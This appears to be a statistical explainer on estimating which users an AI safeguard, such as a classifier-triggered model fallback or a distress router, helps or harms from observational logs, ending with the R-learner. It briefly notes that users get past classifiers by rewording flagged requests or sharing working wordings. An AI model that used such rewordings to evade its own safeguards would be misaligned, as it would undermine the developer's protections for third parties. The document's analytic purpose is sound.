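# Estimating which users an AI safeguard helps or harms from non-randomised logs

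## How deployed AI safeguards choose their users, and what the logs record

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants build in safeguards, which are measures that the system applies to only some requests or users to prevent harm. A safeguard may refuse a request, show the number of a crisis line, or switch to another model, either a more careful one or a weaker one that can do less damage if misused. Most requests don't trigger a safeguard, and a routing rule selects those that do. The rule usually consists of a classifier, which is a smaller AI model that scores text for one kind of danger, and a cut-off score above which the safeguard comes on.

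A safeguard can help some users and fail others. For example, switching to a more careful model might steady someone in a crisis but exasperate a novelist who is writing about one. To learn which users benefit, a company could randomly decide whether to apply the safeguard to each eligible request, then compare how the users fare. Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW*, a study of how refusals affect users' engagement, that ethical and operational concerns constrain such experiments at the leading labs, and that outside platforms, which reach the models through a fixed interface, cannot run them at all.

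That leaves the log, the file in which a service keeps a row for each request or conversation. Three parts of a row matter here. The covariates, X, are everything that the company recorded before the safeguard decision and that an analyst can use, such as the text of the request, the earlier conversation and the age of the account. The treatment, W, is 1 if the safeguard came on and 0 if it did not. The outcome, Y, is something the company measured about the user afterwards, perhaps whether the user finished the task or came back the next week. (Which outcomes deserve to count as help or harm is a hard question of its own.)

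The R-learner, a two-step statistical method, uses such rows to estimate how a safeguard's effect varies between kinds of user. It has a strong mathematical guarantee, but how useful that guarantee is on deployment data depends largely on how companies assign their safeguards, which determines whether W is 1 or 0 in each row.

### Fallback on Anthropic's Fable models

Fable is Anthropic's line of highly capable models for the general public. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request for offensive cybersecurity work, a large share of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. When a classifier fires, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Opus 4.8 handles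 cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles the rest. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning and provides no substitute answer.

Whether a safeguard acts on a request depends on the request's apparent risk and on the developer's caution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company writes rules that separate permitted from restricted content, builds training data from the rules, and trains the classifier on the data. Anthropic sets the boundary with a deliberate safety margin, so the classifier also fires on some requests that are very likely harmless. The boundary also changes over time. In Anthropic's own testing, an update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. At the launch in June, Anthropic put fallbacks at fewer than 5% of sessions.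 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, counted them in about 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index, mostly science questions. The treated rows in a Fable log are therefore few and are not a representative sample of users' requests.

Several details of the mechanism would trip up an analyst who took "W = 1" at face value.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of the user, uploaded files and web search results. Two people can type the same message and only one of them gets the fallback, because that person also attached a document that triggered it. A log that keeps only the typed messages doesn't record why the two were treated differently.

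After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Ten later messages may go to Opus even though no classifier flagged them, and an analyst who treats each message as a separate case will count one decision eleven times. The natural unit of analysis for Fable is therefore the conversation, or the first flagged request in it. Users can also edit the flagged message and try again, which often works. The edited message is partly a result of the safeguard, so it can't be used as a covariate, because covariates must predate the decision.

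Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user either rewrites it or sends it to a weaker model by hand. Developers who use Fable through the programming interface (API) get no fallback unless they have configured one. Without a fallback, the API returns a stop reason with code 200, the standard web code for success, so a log that kept only status codes would show a blocked request as answered. A flag can therefore lead to an Opus answer, a pause or no answer, which are three different treatments. Users who turn switching off have presumably experienced it and disliked it, so they don't represent other users well.

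Safeguards can also depend on the user's account. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own classifiers and fallbacks, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "a range of account trust signals" among the factors the company considers when refining them. It also describes two verification programmes with looser restrictions for their members, one for legitimate defensive security work and one for life-science organisations. The cybersecurity programme covers Opus 5 but, for now, not Opus 5.5. For Fable, Anthropic has so far said only that it plans to consider ways to open access for cyberdefence and biology research. Where exemptions exist, the exempt users include verified professionals, who would probably have got better results than other people with any model.

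### A gap of five points on Agents' Last Exam

Fable's fallback has already produced a comparison of the kind that a log invites. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as parsing a company's financial filings or laying out a circuit board. An AI agent works on each task in a virtual machine, and in most cases a script checks the result. In the benchmark's own paper, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, report that Fable 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 22.0% of the public tasks. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% in the same software. (These are mid-2026 scores. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a later version with 122 public tasks, the top model passes 45.9%.)

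*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, breaks down Fable's pass rate by whether the safeguard diverted work to Opus 4.8. The rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where work was diverted.

The safeguard's effect on the diverted tasks is the difference between their observed pass rate, 17.6%, and the rate Fable would have achieved on them without the diversion. If Fable would have passed 30%, the safeguard lowered the pass rate by about twelve points. If it would have passed 17.6%, the safeguard had no effect, and if 10%, the switch helped. The two published percentages are compatible with all three. The gap of about five points between them may reflect the tasks themselves, because the classifiers selected tasks for their content, largely scientific, and such tasks may be harder or easier than the others for any model. Opus 4.8's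 score of 15.8% can't stand in for Fable's missing rate, because it covers the whole public set and because some switches came mid-task, after Fable had done part of the work.

The figures are also inconsistent. The article puts Fable's refusal rate at about 35%, but a weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% equals 22.0% only if about 15% of the tasks were diverted. On a public set of 152 tasks, that means between 23 and 53 were diverted, few enough that chance alone would often produce a five-point gap. The record of treatment was also easy to lose, because Claude Code logged each switch as a separate event and not in the answer. An evaluator who kept only the answers would have credited Opus's work to Fable.

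The same problem can also bias a comparison in the opposite direction. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model may look worse than the smaller one in the router's logs merely because it received the harder queries.

### Two outcomes for each user, one of them in the log

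Statisticians have a notation for the missing number. They write Y(1) for the outcome that a user would have with the safeguard and Y(0) for the outcome that the same user would have without it, and they call the pair potential outcomes. The effect on that user is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). No log contains it, because each row shows only one member of the pair:

Y = W · Y(1) + (1 − W) · Y(0).

With W = 1 the second term vanishes and the row shows Y(1); with W = 0 it shows Y(0). Effects on single users are therefore out of reach, but averages may not be. The conditional effect is the average difference that the safeguard makes among users with the same covariates x:

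τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

τ(x) is known as the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). It averages over users with the same x, who may still react in opposite ways.

The routing rule determines the propensity, e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x), which is the probability that a user with covariates x gets the safeguard. In a coin-toss experiment, it is 0.5 for everybody. On Fable, it is presumably close to zero for questions about holiday itineraries. It was close to one for biology and cybersecurity questions at launch, when the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

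What a log gives directly is the observational contrast, the difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated users with the same x:

E[Y | W = 1, X = x] − E[Y | W = 0, X = x].

This equals τ(x) if, among users with the same x, whether a user gets the safeguard is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. In symbols, the pair Y(0), Y(1) is independent of W given X. The treated users at x have mean outcome E[Y(1) | W = 1, X = x], and independence makes this equal to the mean of Y(1) over all users at x. Likewise, the mean outcome of the untreated users at x equals the mean of Y(0) over all users at x. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives τ(x).

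Confounding occurs when a factor affects both who gets the safeguard and how they fare. The analyst can remove it by comparing users who are alike on that factor, but only if the factor is among the recorded covariates. Otherwise there is hidden confounding, which no comparison of the recorded columns will remove. For routers, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding.

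Frauen and colleagues distinguish identifiability, whether the effect could be learned from the data at all, from estimation, how well it can be measured with a finite sample. More rows improve only estimation. In their example, an automated judge is biased towards long answers, and collecting more of its verdicts gives a more precise estimate of the biased score but not a better measure of what users wanted.

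The contrast also requires overlap, which means that at every x some users get the safeguard and some do not, so e(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some small positive η. If the classifier diverts every virology question, there are no untreated users to average over at that x.

Overlap is in tension with the absence of hidden confounding. Suppose that a routing rule uses only a classifier score with a fixed cut-off, and that the company logs the score. The log then contains everything that determined assignment, which rules out hidden confounding. But at any given score either every user gets the safeguard or none does, so overlap fails completely. If users with identical covariates did get different treatment, something outside the covariates must have made the difference. The analyst then has to ask whether it was harmless chance or a possible confounder, such as an account trust signal.

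### OpenAI's router and the distressed user

Fable's classifiers respond mostly to the subject of a request, but OpenAI's router for ChatGPT also responds to the state of the user, which makes confounding hard to avoid. In September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), whichever model the user had picked. The router was in use by the time OpenAI published *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog that the routing works message by message, the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model when a user asks.

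The unit of treatment is therefore the message, whereas on Fable it is closer to the conversation. But if a user has four messages routed in one evening and five that are not, and the company measures how the user is doing a week later, all nine messages share that one outcome.

The larger difficulty is that acutely distressed users are more likely to have a bad week whether or not they are routed. Routed users will therefore tend to fare worse than the rest even if the reasoning model helps them, much as people in hospital die more often than people at home. An analyst can adjust for the signs of distress that the router acted on if those signs are visible to the analyst. But some may lie outside the conversation, and a change in May 2026 made this more likely for ChatGPT's safeguards in general.

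OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes on things a user said in earlier conversations that may be relevant to a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. A model trained for this task writes them. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and it may then withhold a detail or try to calm the situation where it would otherwise have answered normally. OpenAI presents the summaries as context for ChatGPT's answers, not as an input to the router. But a refusal based on a summary is also a safeguard, so the summaries help determine which users receive one.

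If two users send the same harmless-looking request and only one gets a guarded reply, an analyst who sees only the current conversations cannot tell why. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, so even an analyst inside the company may later find the reply but not the summary behind it. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations, which is good, but some users may still have been treated differently because of a mistake in a summary.

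### Two groups with opposite effects

In an invented example, 2,000 chatbot users have each sent a troubled message. Group A is the 1,000 whose accounts have no earlier distress flag, and group B is the 1,000 whose accounts have one. The safeguard switches a user to a more careful model. The routing rule favours flagged accounts, so the propensity is 0.1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. Within each group, chance alone determines who is switched. The outcome Y is 1 if good and 0 otherwise.

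| | Group A (no earlier flag) | Group B (earlier flag) | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the switch | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Good outcomes among them | 60 (60%) | 400 (50%) | 460 (51.1%) |
| Users without the switch | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Good outcomes among them | 630 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 690 (62.7%) |
| True effect of the switch | −10 points | +20 points | +5 points |

In the raw comparison, shown in the last column, users with the switch had good outcomes 51.1% of the time and users without it 62.7%, so the switch appears to lower the rate by 11.6 points. It actually raises the rate by 5 points on average, because it lowers it by 10 points for half the users and raises it by 20 for the other half.

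The missing outcomes show where the error comes from. Without the switch, the 900 users who got it would have had 70 good outcomes in group A (70% of 100) and 240 in group B (30% of 800), or 34.4% in all. With the switch, 51.1% had good outcomes, a gain of 16.7 points. But the 1,100 users in the comparison group had good outcomes 62.7% of the time, which is 28.3 points more often than the switched users would have had without the switch. The raw comparison subtracts this 28.3-point difference from the real gain of 16.7 and arrives at −11.6. Two million users in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be −11.6.

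This problem is easy to fix here because the log records the flag and each group includes users with and without the safeguard. Comparing these users within each group gives −10 for group A and +20 for group B, which are the two values of τ(x).

Knowing the effect in each group allows a better decision than knowing only the average. If the company switched nobody, 50% of its users would have a good outcome. Switching everybody would raise that to 55%, the existing rule gives 57.5%, and switching only group B would give 60%. A manager who believed the raw comparison would abolish the safeguard, which is the worst of these options. A manager who knew only the true average effect of +5 percentage points would extend it to everyone, which is still worse than keeping the existing rule.

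When the only covariate is a single recorded flag, the analyst can estimate τ(x) from a table of averages. The covariates in a real log include free text and long histories, so hardly any two rows share the same x, and the analyst has to estimate τ(x) from users with similar covariates.

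## What it means to say a safeguard helped or harmed a user

If an analyst finds that τ(x) is −10 percentage points for some kind of user, the estimate supports only the claim that users like these fare worse with the safeguard on average. It does not show that a particular user would have been fine without the safeguard and was not fine with it, or that the safeguard harmed a definite share of the group, such as one user in ten. Readers could take the statement "the safeguard harmed these users" to mean any of these three things.

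Saying that a safeguard helped or harmed a particular user requires comparing that user's potential outcomes with and without it, and the log records only one of them. A support worker who reads a transcript and concludes that a refusal made things worse is guessing how the conversation would otherwise have gone. The guess may be good, but data from other users can't confirm it, however much there is. The exact share of users harmed usually can't be determined either, although the data do limit the range of possible values.

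### Limits on the share harmed

When the outcome is simply good or bad, every user with covariates x belongs to one of four types. Some would have a good outcome either way, and some would have a bad one either way. The safeguard helps the users who would have a good outcome only with it, and harms those who would have a good outcome only without it. Write μ0 for the rate of good outcomes at x without the safeguard and μ1 for the rate with it. Then

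max(0, μ0 − μ1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

The lower limit holds because the safeguard changes the rate of good outcomes by the share of users it helps minus the share it harms. If the rate falls by ten points, the safeguard must have harmed at least 10% of users, and more if it also helped some. The upper limit holds because every harmed user would have a good outcome without the safeguard and a bad outcome with it, so the harmed share can't exceed either μ0 or 1 − μ1.

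In group A of the earlier two-group example, the switch to a more careful model lowers the rate from 70% to 60%, so it harms between 10% and 40% of the group. The rates would be the same whether it harmed 10% and helped nobody or harmed 40% and helped 30%. In group B, the switch raises the rate from 30% to 50% and harms between 0% and 30% of the group. It may therefore harm a larger share of group B, where it raises the rate, than of group A, where it lowers it.

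Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that these limits are the tightest possible from the data, even with infinitely many rows. In his simplest example, each user's two potential outcomes are independent coin tosses, so the average effect is zero but the change still harms a quarter of users. The limits meet only when the outcome at x is certain with the safeguard or certain without it. For instance, if the rate of good outcomes at x falls from 10% without the safeguard to 0% with it, the safeguard harmed exactly 10% of users at x.

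Better covariates can narrow the limits even when more rows cannot. An analyst who ignored the distress flag and pooled the two groups would see good outcomes rise from 50% to 55%, and could conclude only that the switch harms between 0% and 45% of users. Averaging the separate limits for the two equal-sized groups gives 5% to 35%, so an analyst who used the flag could conclude that the switch harms some users. Kallus found the same pattern in data on French job seekers, where replacing private job counselling with public counselling slightly raised re-employment on average. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero without covariates and above zero with them.

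These results assume overlap and no hidden confounding. If μ0 or μ1 is estimated wrongly from the log, the limits are wrong too. The limits also don't identify which users are harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the people whose estimated τ(x) is zero or below, which here means group A, but up to 30% of group B could also be harmed.

### Whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call this kind of harm counterfactual because it compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. They contrast it with interventionist harm, where a treatment worsens the expected outcome given what the decision-maker knows about the patient. When the outcome is either good or bad, interventionist harm means a negative τ(x). Statisticians disagree about which kind to use when deciding who gets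 a treatment, and a company that acts on its estimates is choosing between them, perhaps without noticing.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues for the counterfactual sense. Imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% and kill a different 10%. If it also relieves pain, a patient with mild pain would gladly take it in the first case and might well refuse it in the second, although the average effect on survival is zero in both.

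Mueller and Pearl also show that confounded records can help distinguish such cases when combined with a trial. In their example, 49% of men survive when assigned the drug in the trial and 21% survive when denied it. Among men who choose for themselves, 70% survive. That is 49 more survivors per 100 men than if no one took the drug. Only the drug can account for the difference, so it must save at least 49% of men. It can't save more, because only 49% survive on it. The average gain is 28 points, so the drug must also kill 21%. Women have almost identical trial results but different records, and the same kind of reasoning shows that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none. An AI company with a small experiment and a large log could try this if both cover the same population and users respond to a safeguard in the same way in both.

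Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". They mainly argue that treating exactly those patients whose conditional effect is positive produces the most recoveries, so any rule that uses the same information and decides differently produces fewer. They add that nobody can check a policy designed around individual effects, because those effects can't be observed even afterwards. Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they promote neither approach, agree that when the outcome is death, optimising for counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths.

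The disagreement is about whether a bad outcome that the treatment causes should count for more than one that it would have prevented. If the two count equally, the decision depends only on whether τ(x), the share helped minus the share harmed, is positive. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply to Mueller and Pearl in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, arguing that the two camps would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

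Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, combine both positions in one rule: treat only if the share helped is more than (1 + λ) times the share harmed. Setting λ to 0 gives Dawid and Senn's rule, and a larger λ gives more weight to avoiding harm. Limits on the two shares are sometimes enough to apply the rule, although critics had objected that it is mostly useless because nobody knows the share harmed. In group B, the worst case is 50% helped and 30% harmed, so switching the group is justified as long as a harmed user counts for less than one and two-thirds times as much as a helped one. In group A, switching is not justified for any λ.

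We can settle more cases if we assume that no hidden kind of user has a lower chance of a good outcome with the treatment than without it. Watson and Beckers's formula then cuts the upper limit in group B from 30% to just under 19%, and the switch would pass even if a harmed user counted double. But that assumption is hard to defend for a safeguard. Group B may well contain novelists whose work set off the distress flag, and a more careful model could lower their chances of a good outcome.

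Giving extra weight to harm can also lead to absurd choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two are independent, 6 players in 42 would die only with the first gun and 5 in 42 only with the second. If a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, switching to the second gun means a loss of 10 against a gain of 6, so the deadlier gun is preferred. The numbers are the same for two snakebite antidotes that fail for people with different, unrelated genetic conditions. But reluctance to switch is easier to understand there, because the second antidote would fail particular people whom the first would have saved.

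Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to average over luck before comparing the options and reserve the extra weight for lasting differences between people. Safeguards involve both. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same user could get a tactful refusal on one try and a clumsy one on the next, but whether that user is writing a novel or is in danger stays the same.

A company that ranks several safeguards by how many users each leaves better off can also get a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, constructed an example with three options for tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, from death to a full cure. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. But going untreated leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics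 would. This happens because the count ignores how much better or worse off each patient is. A refusal, a crisis message and a model switch could form the same circle if the company graded outcomes on a scale. Scoring each outcome and comparing the averages always gives a consistent order, though the order depends on the scores chosen.

τ(x) is the right guide to who should get a safeguard if the company weighs gains and losses equally. If the company gives losses more weight, it has to state how much more, and the limits may then be too wide for it to decide.

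### What counts as a good outcome

All of this assumes that Y measures something worth caring about. Logs record behaviour, and the same behaviour can result from either help or harm.

A log might record the outcome of a crisis referral as Y = 1 if the user returns within a week and Y = 0 otherwise. A user who rings the helpline, gets an appointment and no longer needs the chatbot would be recorded as Y = 0, but so would one who feels rejected and stops asking for help. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call the second outcome "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argue from counselling theory that a sudden refusal during an emotional conversation can leave a person ashamed and less willing to seek help. The paper is conceptual, with one user's account and no data on how often this happens, but it is enough to show that departures should not count as successes by default.

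A user's return is also an ambiguous sign that a safeguard helped. A user whose biology question triggered a fallback may return several times to try new wordings, and an engagement metric would count those visits as satisfaction. Counting completed tasks avoids that mistake, but it makes little sense for someone who was in distress and had no task.

The outcome that matters may also take too long to observe. A company might care how a distressed user is doing in six months but have only a week of data. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) works with a standard solution. The analyst takes an older dataset that contains the long-term outcome and learns to predict it from covariates and short-term signs, called surrogates. The prediction then replaces the missing outcome in the new data.

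The method requires surrogacy, meaning that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. It also requires the link between surrogates and outcome to be the same in both datasets. Ma and colleagues call surrogacy a strong assumption and note that it can't be tested with the short-term data alone. A crisis referral would probably violate surrogacy. If the referral works by getting someone to a therapist, most of the benefit happens outside the chatbot and may not show up in next week's messages.

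Companies can also use a language model to label the outcome of each conversation. Suppose this model correctly labels 90% of good outcomes but mislabels 10% of bad ones as good. In group A, 58% of switched users and 66% of the others would then be labelled as having good outcomes, so the true effect of −10 points would appear as −8, which is a tolerable error. But the more careful model may write in a warm, thorough style that leads to a good label even when the user got nothing from the conversation. If 30% of bad outcomes among switched users are mislabelled as good, the figure is 66% for both switched users and the others, and the estimate no longer shows the harm. An analyst should therefore have people check a sample of labels separately for switched users and the others, because the labelling model's overall accuracy would not reveal this error.

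### The people a misuse safeguard protects

A crisis message is meant to help the user who receives it, whereas a safeguard against misuse is meant mainly to protect people who don't appear in the log, such as those who might catch an engineered disease or lose their savings to a hacker.

Suppose that a biology fallback lowers the rate of completed tasks by 10 percentage points across 100,000 harmless requests, which adds 10,000 failures to the log. If the fallback also stops one person from making a pathogen, that is logged as one more failure, even though completing the task would have been the disaster. User-level estimates for such a safeguard therefore count the failed harmless requests but omit the benefit of preventing the pathogen. A company that switched the safeguard off wherever τ(x) was negative would switch it off almost everywhere.

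A company can still use the estimates to identify which legitimate users the safeguard harms most, and so where a more precise classifier or a verification programme would help most. But whether the safeguard is worth that harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much the safeguard reduces that likelihood, and the company needs other evidence for both.

### Which treatment the effect belongs to

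On Fable, a flag doesn't always lead to an answer from another model, so the analyst has to choose whether W = 1 means the flag or the other model's answer.

Medical researchers have the same choice when patients don't take what a trial offers them. Watson and Beckers use data from JOBS II, a randomised trial that offered unemployed workers in Michigan a place in a job-search programme. Only 54% of those who received the offer attended. If the programme does nothing for people who don't attend, the average effect of the offer is 54% of the average effect on those who do. Either average can be correct, depending on whether researchers want to know the effect of offering the programme or of attending it.

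For safeguards, the company should choose which effect to estimate based on the decision it is considering. If it wants to move the classifier's cut-off, it needs the effect of the flag, including any pauses and abandoned requests, because moving the cut-off changes who gets flagged but not how users react to flags. If it wants to know whether the replacement model serves flagged users well, it needs the effect of receiving that model. This is harder to estimate, because users who opt out of switching may differ from the rest in ways the log doesn't record.

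Using the notation Y(1) also assumes that the treatment comes in one version. Gelman and Mikhaeil cite the usual statement of this assumption, that a person's outcome under treatment is the same however the treatment came about. A fallback to Opus 4.8 and one to Opus 5 are different versions, and so are a switch at the first message and a switch halfway through a long task. If an analyst codes them all as W = 1, τ(x) becomes an average over the mixture of versions that users at x received. That average may be accurate for last month but wrong for next month if the company has replaced one of the models by then. An analyst who records the version and the time of the switch can estimate the effects separately, if there are enough rows.

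The effect on a user also depends on how long the treatment lasts. A single switched reply might waste a minute of the user's time. A switch that lasts for the rest of the conversation might make them abandon the project, and months of strict treatment on an account might drive them to a competitor. We can't estimate the effect on a conversation or an account by multiplying the effect of one message, because people adapt. Some learn to phrase their requests differently, and others give up after a few refusals.

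### One decision, with the rest left alone

ChatGPT's router decides at every message whether to turn the safeguard on. In such a system, the simplest well-defined effect is that of a single decision. X contains the history up to that decision, including earlier messages, earlier switches and the user's reactions to them. Y(1) is the later outcome if the safeguard comes on at that point, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. In both cases, later decisions follow the existing routing rule.

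Later switches then count as consequences of the present one. If a switch tonight calms a user, so that the router doesn't switch them tomorrow, the benefit of avoiding that second switch is part of tonight's effect. The analyst doesn't need to separate out the effects of later decisions, and has to address confounding only for the present one. But the estimate holds only while the rest of the system stays roughly the same.

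Covariates must predate the decision, even when a later variable predicts the outcome well. Suppose that 100 users get the switch and 100 similar users don't, and that half of each group is mildly distressed and half severely. With or without the switch, 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases end the week well, so the true effect is zero. But the switch makes everyone sound calm in their next message, whereas without it only the mild cases do.

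An analyst who adds the tone of the next message to X will compare calm switched users with calm unswitched users. The calm switched users are half mild and half severe, and 60% of them end the week well. The calm unswitched users are all mild, and 80% of them end the week well, so the switch appears to lower the rate by 20 points. If a switch helps people by calming them, comparing users who are equally calm afterwards can also hide that benefit. Complaints and the user's decision to switch back have to stay out of X for the same reasons.

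### Repeated decisions and effects between users

Sometimes the company wants to know the effect of a whole course of treatment, such as switching a user at every flagged message for a week compared with never switching them. *Overlap-Weighted Orthogonal Meta-Learner for Treatment Effect Estimation over Time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing the outcomes of users who were switched every day with those of users who never were gives a biased answer, even if both groups had the same history on Monday. A user whom Monday's switch calms down may not trigger another on Tuesday, so the users who are switched every day are disproportionately those for whom it isn't working. This makes the full course look worse than it is. Adding Tuesday's mood to X doesn't solve the problem, because that mood is partly a result of Monday's switch.

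One solution is to work backwards. The analyst starts at the last decision and estimates the expected outcome from everything known by then, using users who received the desired treatment at that step. The analyst then uses that expected value as the outcome for the previous decision, and repeats this back to Monday. This requires that, at every step, the log records whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that the desired treatment had some chance of happening.

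That chance shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. With group B's propensity of 0.8 at each of five independent decisions, about 33% of users would get the switch every time and about 3 in 10,000 would never get it. Some estimators divide by these probabilities, so a few users who received an unlikely course of treatment can dominate the result. Hess and colleagues instead give more weight to histories from which both courses of treatment were reasonably likely. Their learner is also orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the preliminary estimates have little effect on the final one. It makes better use of the available evidence, but if almost nobody with a given history went a week without a switch, the estimate for that history still depends on very few people.

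Every method so far assumes that one user's treatment has no effect on another user's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Vaccination is the standard example, since a person's risk of falling ill depends partly on whether their friends are vaccinated. Among chatbot users, someone who finds a wording that gets past a classifier may post it in a forum, and colleagues who share a project all lose time when one of them is blocked. If blocked users pass their requests to unblocked friends, the friends' outcomes no longer show what would happen without the safeguard.

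*Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) proves that estimation is possible even when interference and hidden confounding occur together, and applies its method to vaccination and Covid deaths in US counties. But the method requires knowing in advance which units influence one another and how strongly in relative terms. It also assumes that the treatment has the same direct effect on every unit, that a few underlying factors account for the hidden confounding, and that treatment assignment does not depend on earlier outcomes. A chatbot company rarely knows who talks to whom, and its router reacts to how users are doing. Assuming a uniform effect would also rule out the differences between users that the company wants to find. It is more practical to treat a whole team or organisation as one unit wherever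 users plainly affect each other, though this leaves far fewer units to compare.

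## Estimating effects by regressing residuals on residuals

An analyst can't train a model directly on the safeguard's effect, because the log records whether each user finished their task but not whether the safeguard changed that outcome. The R-learner first predicts the outcome and the treatment from the covariates, then subtracts each prediction from the observed value to get a residual. It then fits the effect, τ(x), to the relationship between the outcome residuals and the treatment residuals.

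### Subtracting what the covariates predict

The subtraction comes from econometrics. Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, studied outcomes that depend on some variables in a simple linear way and on others in an unknown way. If the safeguard is the only simple variable, the model is

Y = βW + g(X) + ε.

Here β is the safeguard's effect, assumed to be the same for everyone, g(X) is an unknown function of the covariates, and ε is noise that averages zero at every combination of X and W. An analyst who assumes the wrong shape for g(X) will generally misestimate β, even with unlimited data.

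Robinson's method needs no such assumption. Average both sides of the equation over users with the same covariates. W averages e(X), the noise averages zero and the left side becomes the average outcome, so m(X) = βe(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g(X):

Y − m(X) = β(W − e(X)) + ε.

The outcome residual, on the left, is how much better or worse a user fared than similar users did on average. The treatment residual, W − e(X), is the part of the safeguard decision that the covariates did not predict. β is the slope relating the two. Robinson estimated m and e with flexible regressions, which become accurate only slowly as data accumulate. He proved that the error in β still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows, the usual rate for estimating a single number.

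Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, apply the same subtraction when the effect differs between users. Let μ0(X) be the mean outcome without the safeguard. With it the mean is μ0(X) + τ(X), so

Y = μ0(X) + Wτ(X) + ε.

This equation assumes nothing about the shape of μ0 or τ. W takes only two values, so one mean and one difference describe everything that can happen on average at a given X, and that is as true of yes/no outcomes as of any others. Averaging over users with the same covariates gives m(X) = μ0(X) + e(X)τ(X), and subtracting gives

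Y − m(X) = (W − e(X)) τ(X) + ε.

The baseline μ0 has dropped out, which helps a lot because a user's chance of finishing a task depends mostly on the task and the user, and only a little on the safeguard. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (Xu, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about medicine, where differences in treatment effect are often small compared with differences in patients' baseline risk.

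We can interpret τ(X) as the safeguard's effect only if there is no hidden confounding. If there is, the same algebra holds, but τ(X) is the observational contrast instead.

### The R-loss

The equation suggests a way to score any proposed effect function. Multiply a user's treatment residual by the proposed effect, and see how close the result comes to the user's outcome residual. The R-loss is the average squared miss:

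L(τ) = (1/n) Σ [ (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) τ(Xᵢ) ]².

The hats mark estimates, and n is the number of rows. The R-learner picks the function τ that minimises this loss plus a penalty for complexity. Without the penalty, a flexible function could fit the noise in individual rows. Nie and Wager named the method after both Robinson and its use of residuals.

Because the R-loss is an ordinary squared error, standard software can minimise it. Nie and Wager use the lasso, which is a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. A neural network would also work. The analyst only needs to check that the method finds a function with a low R-loss on new data. They don't have to check how the method handles confounding, because using residuals already adjusts for the recorded confounders.

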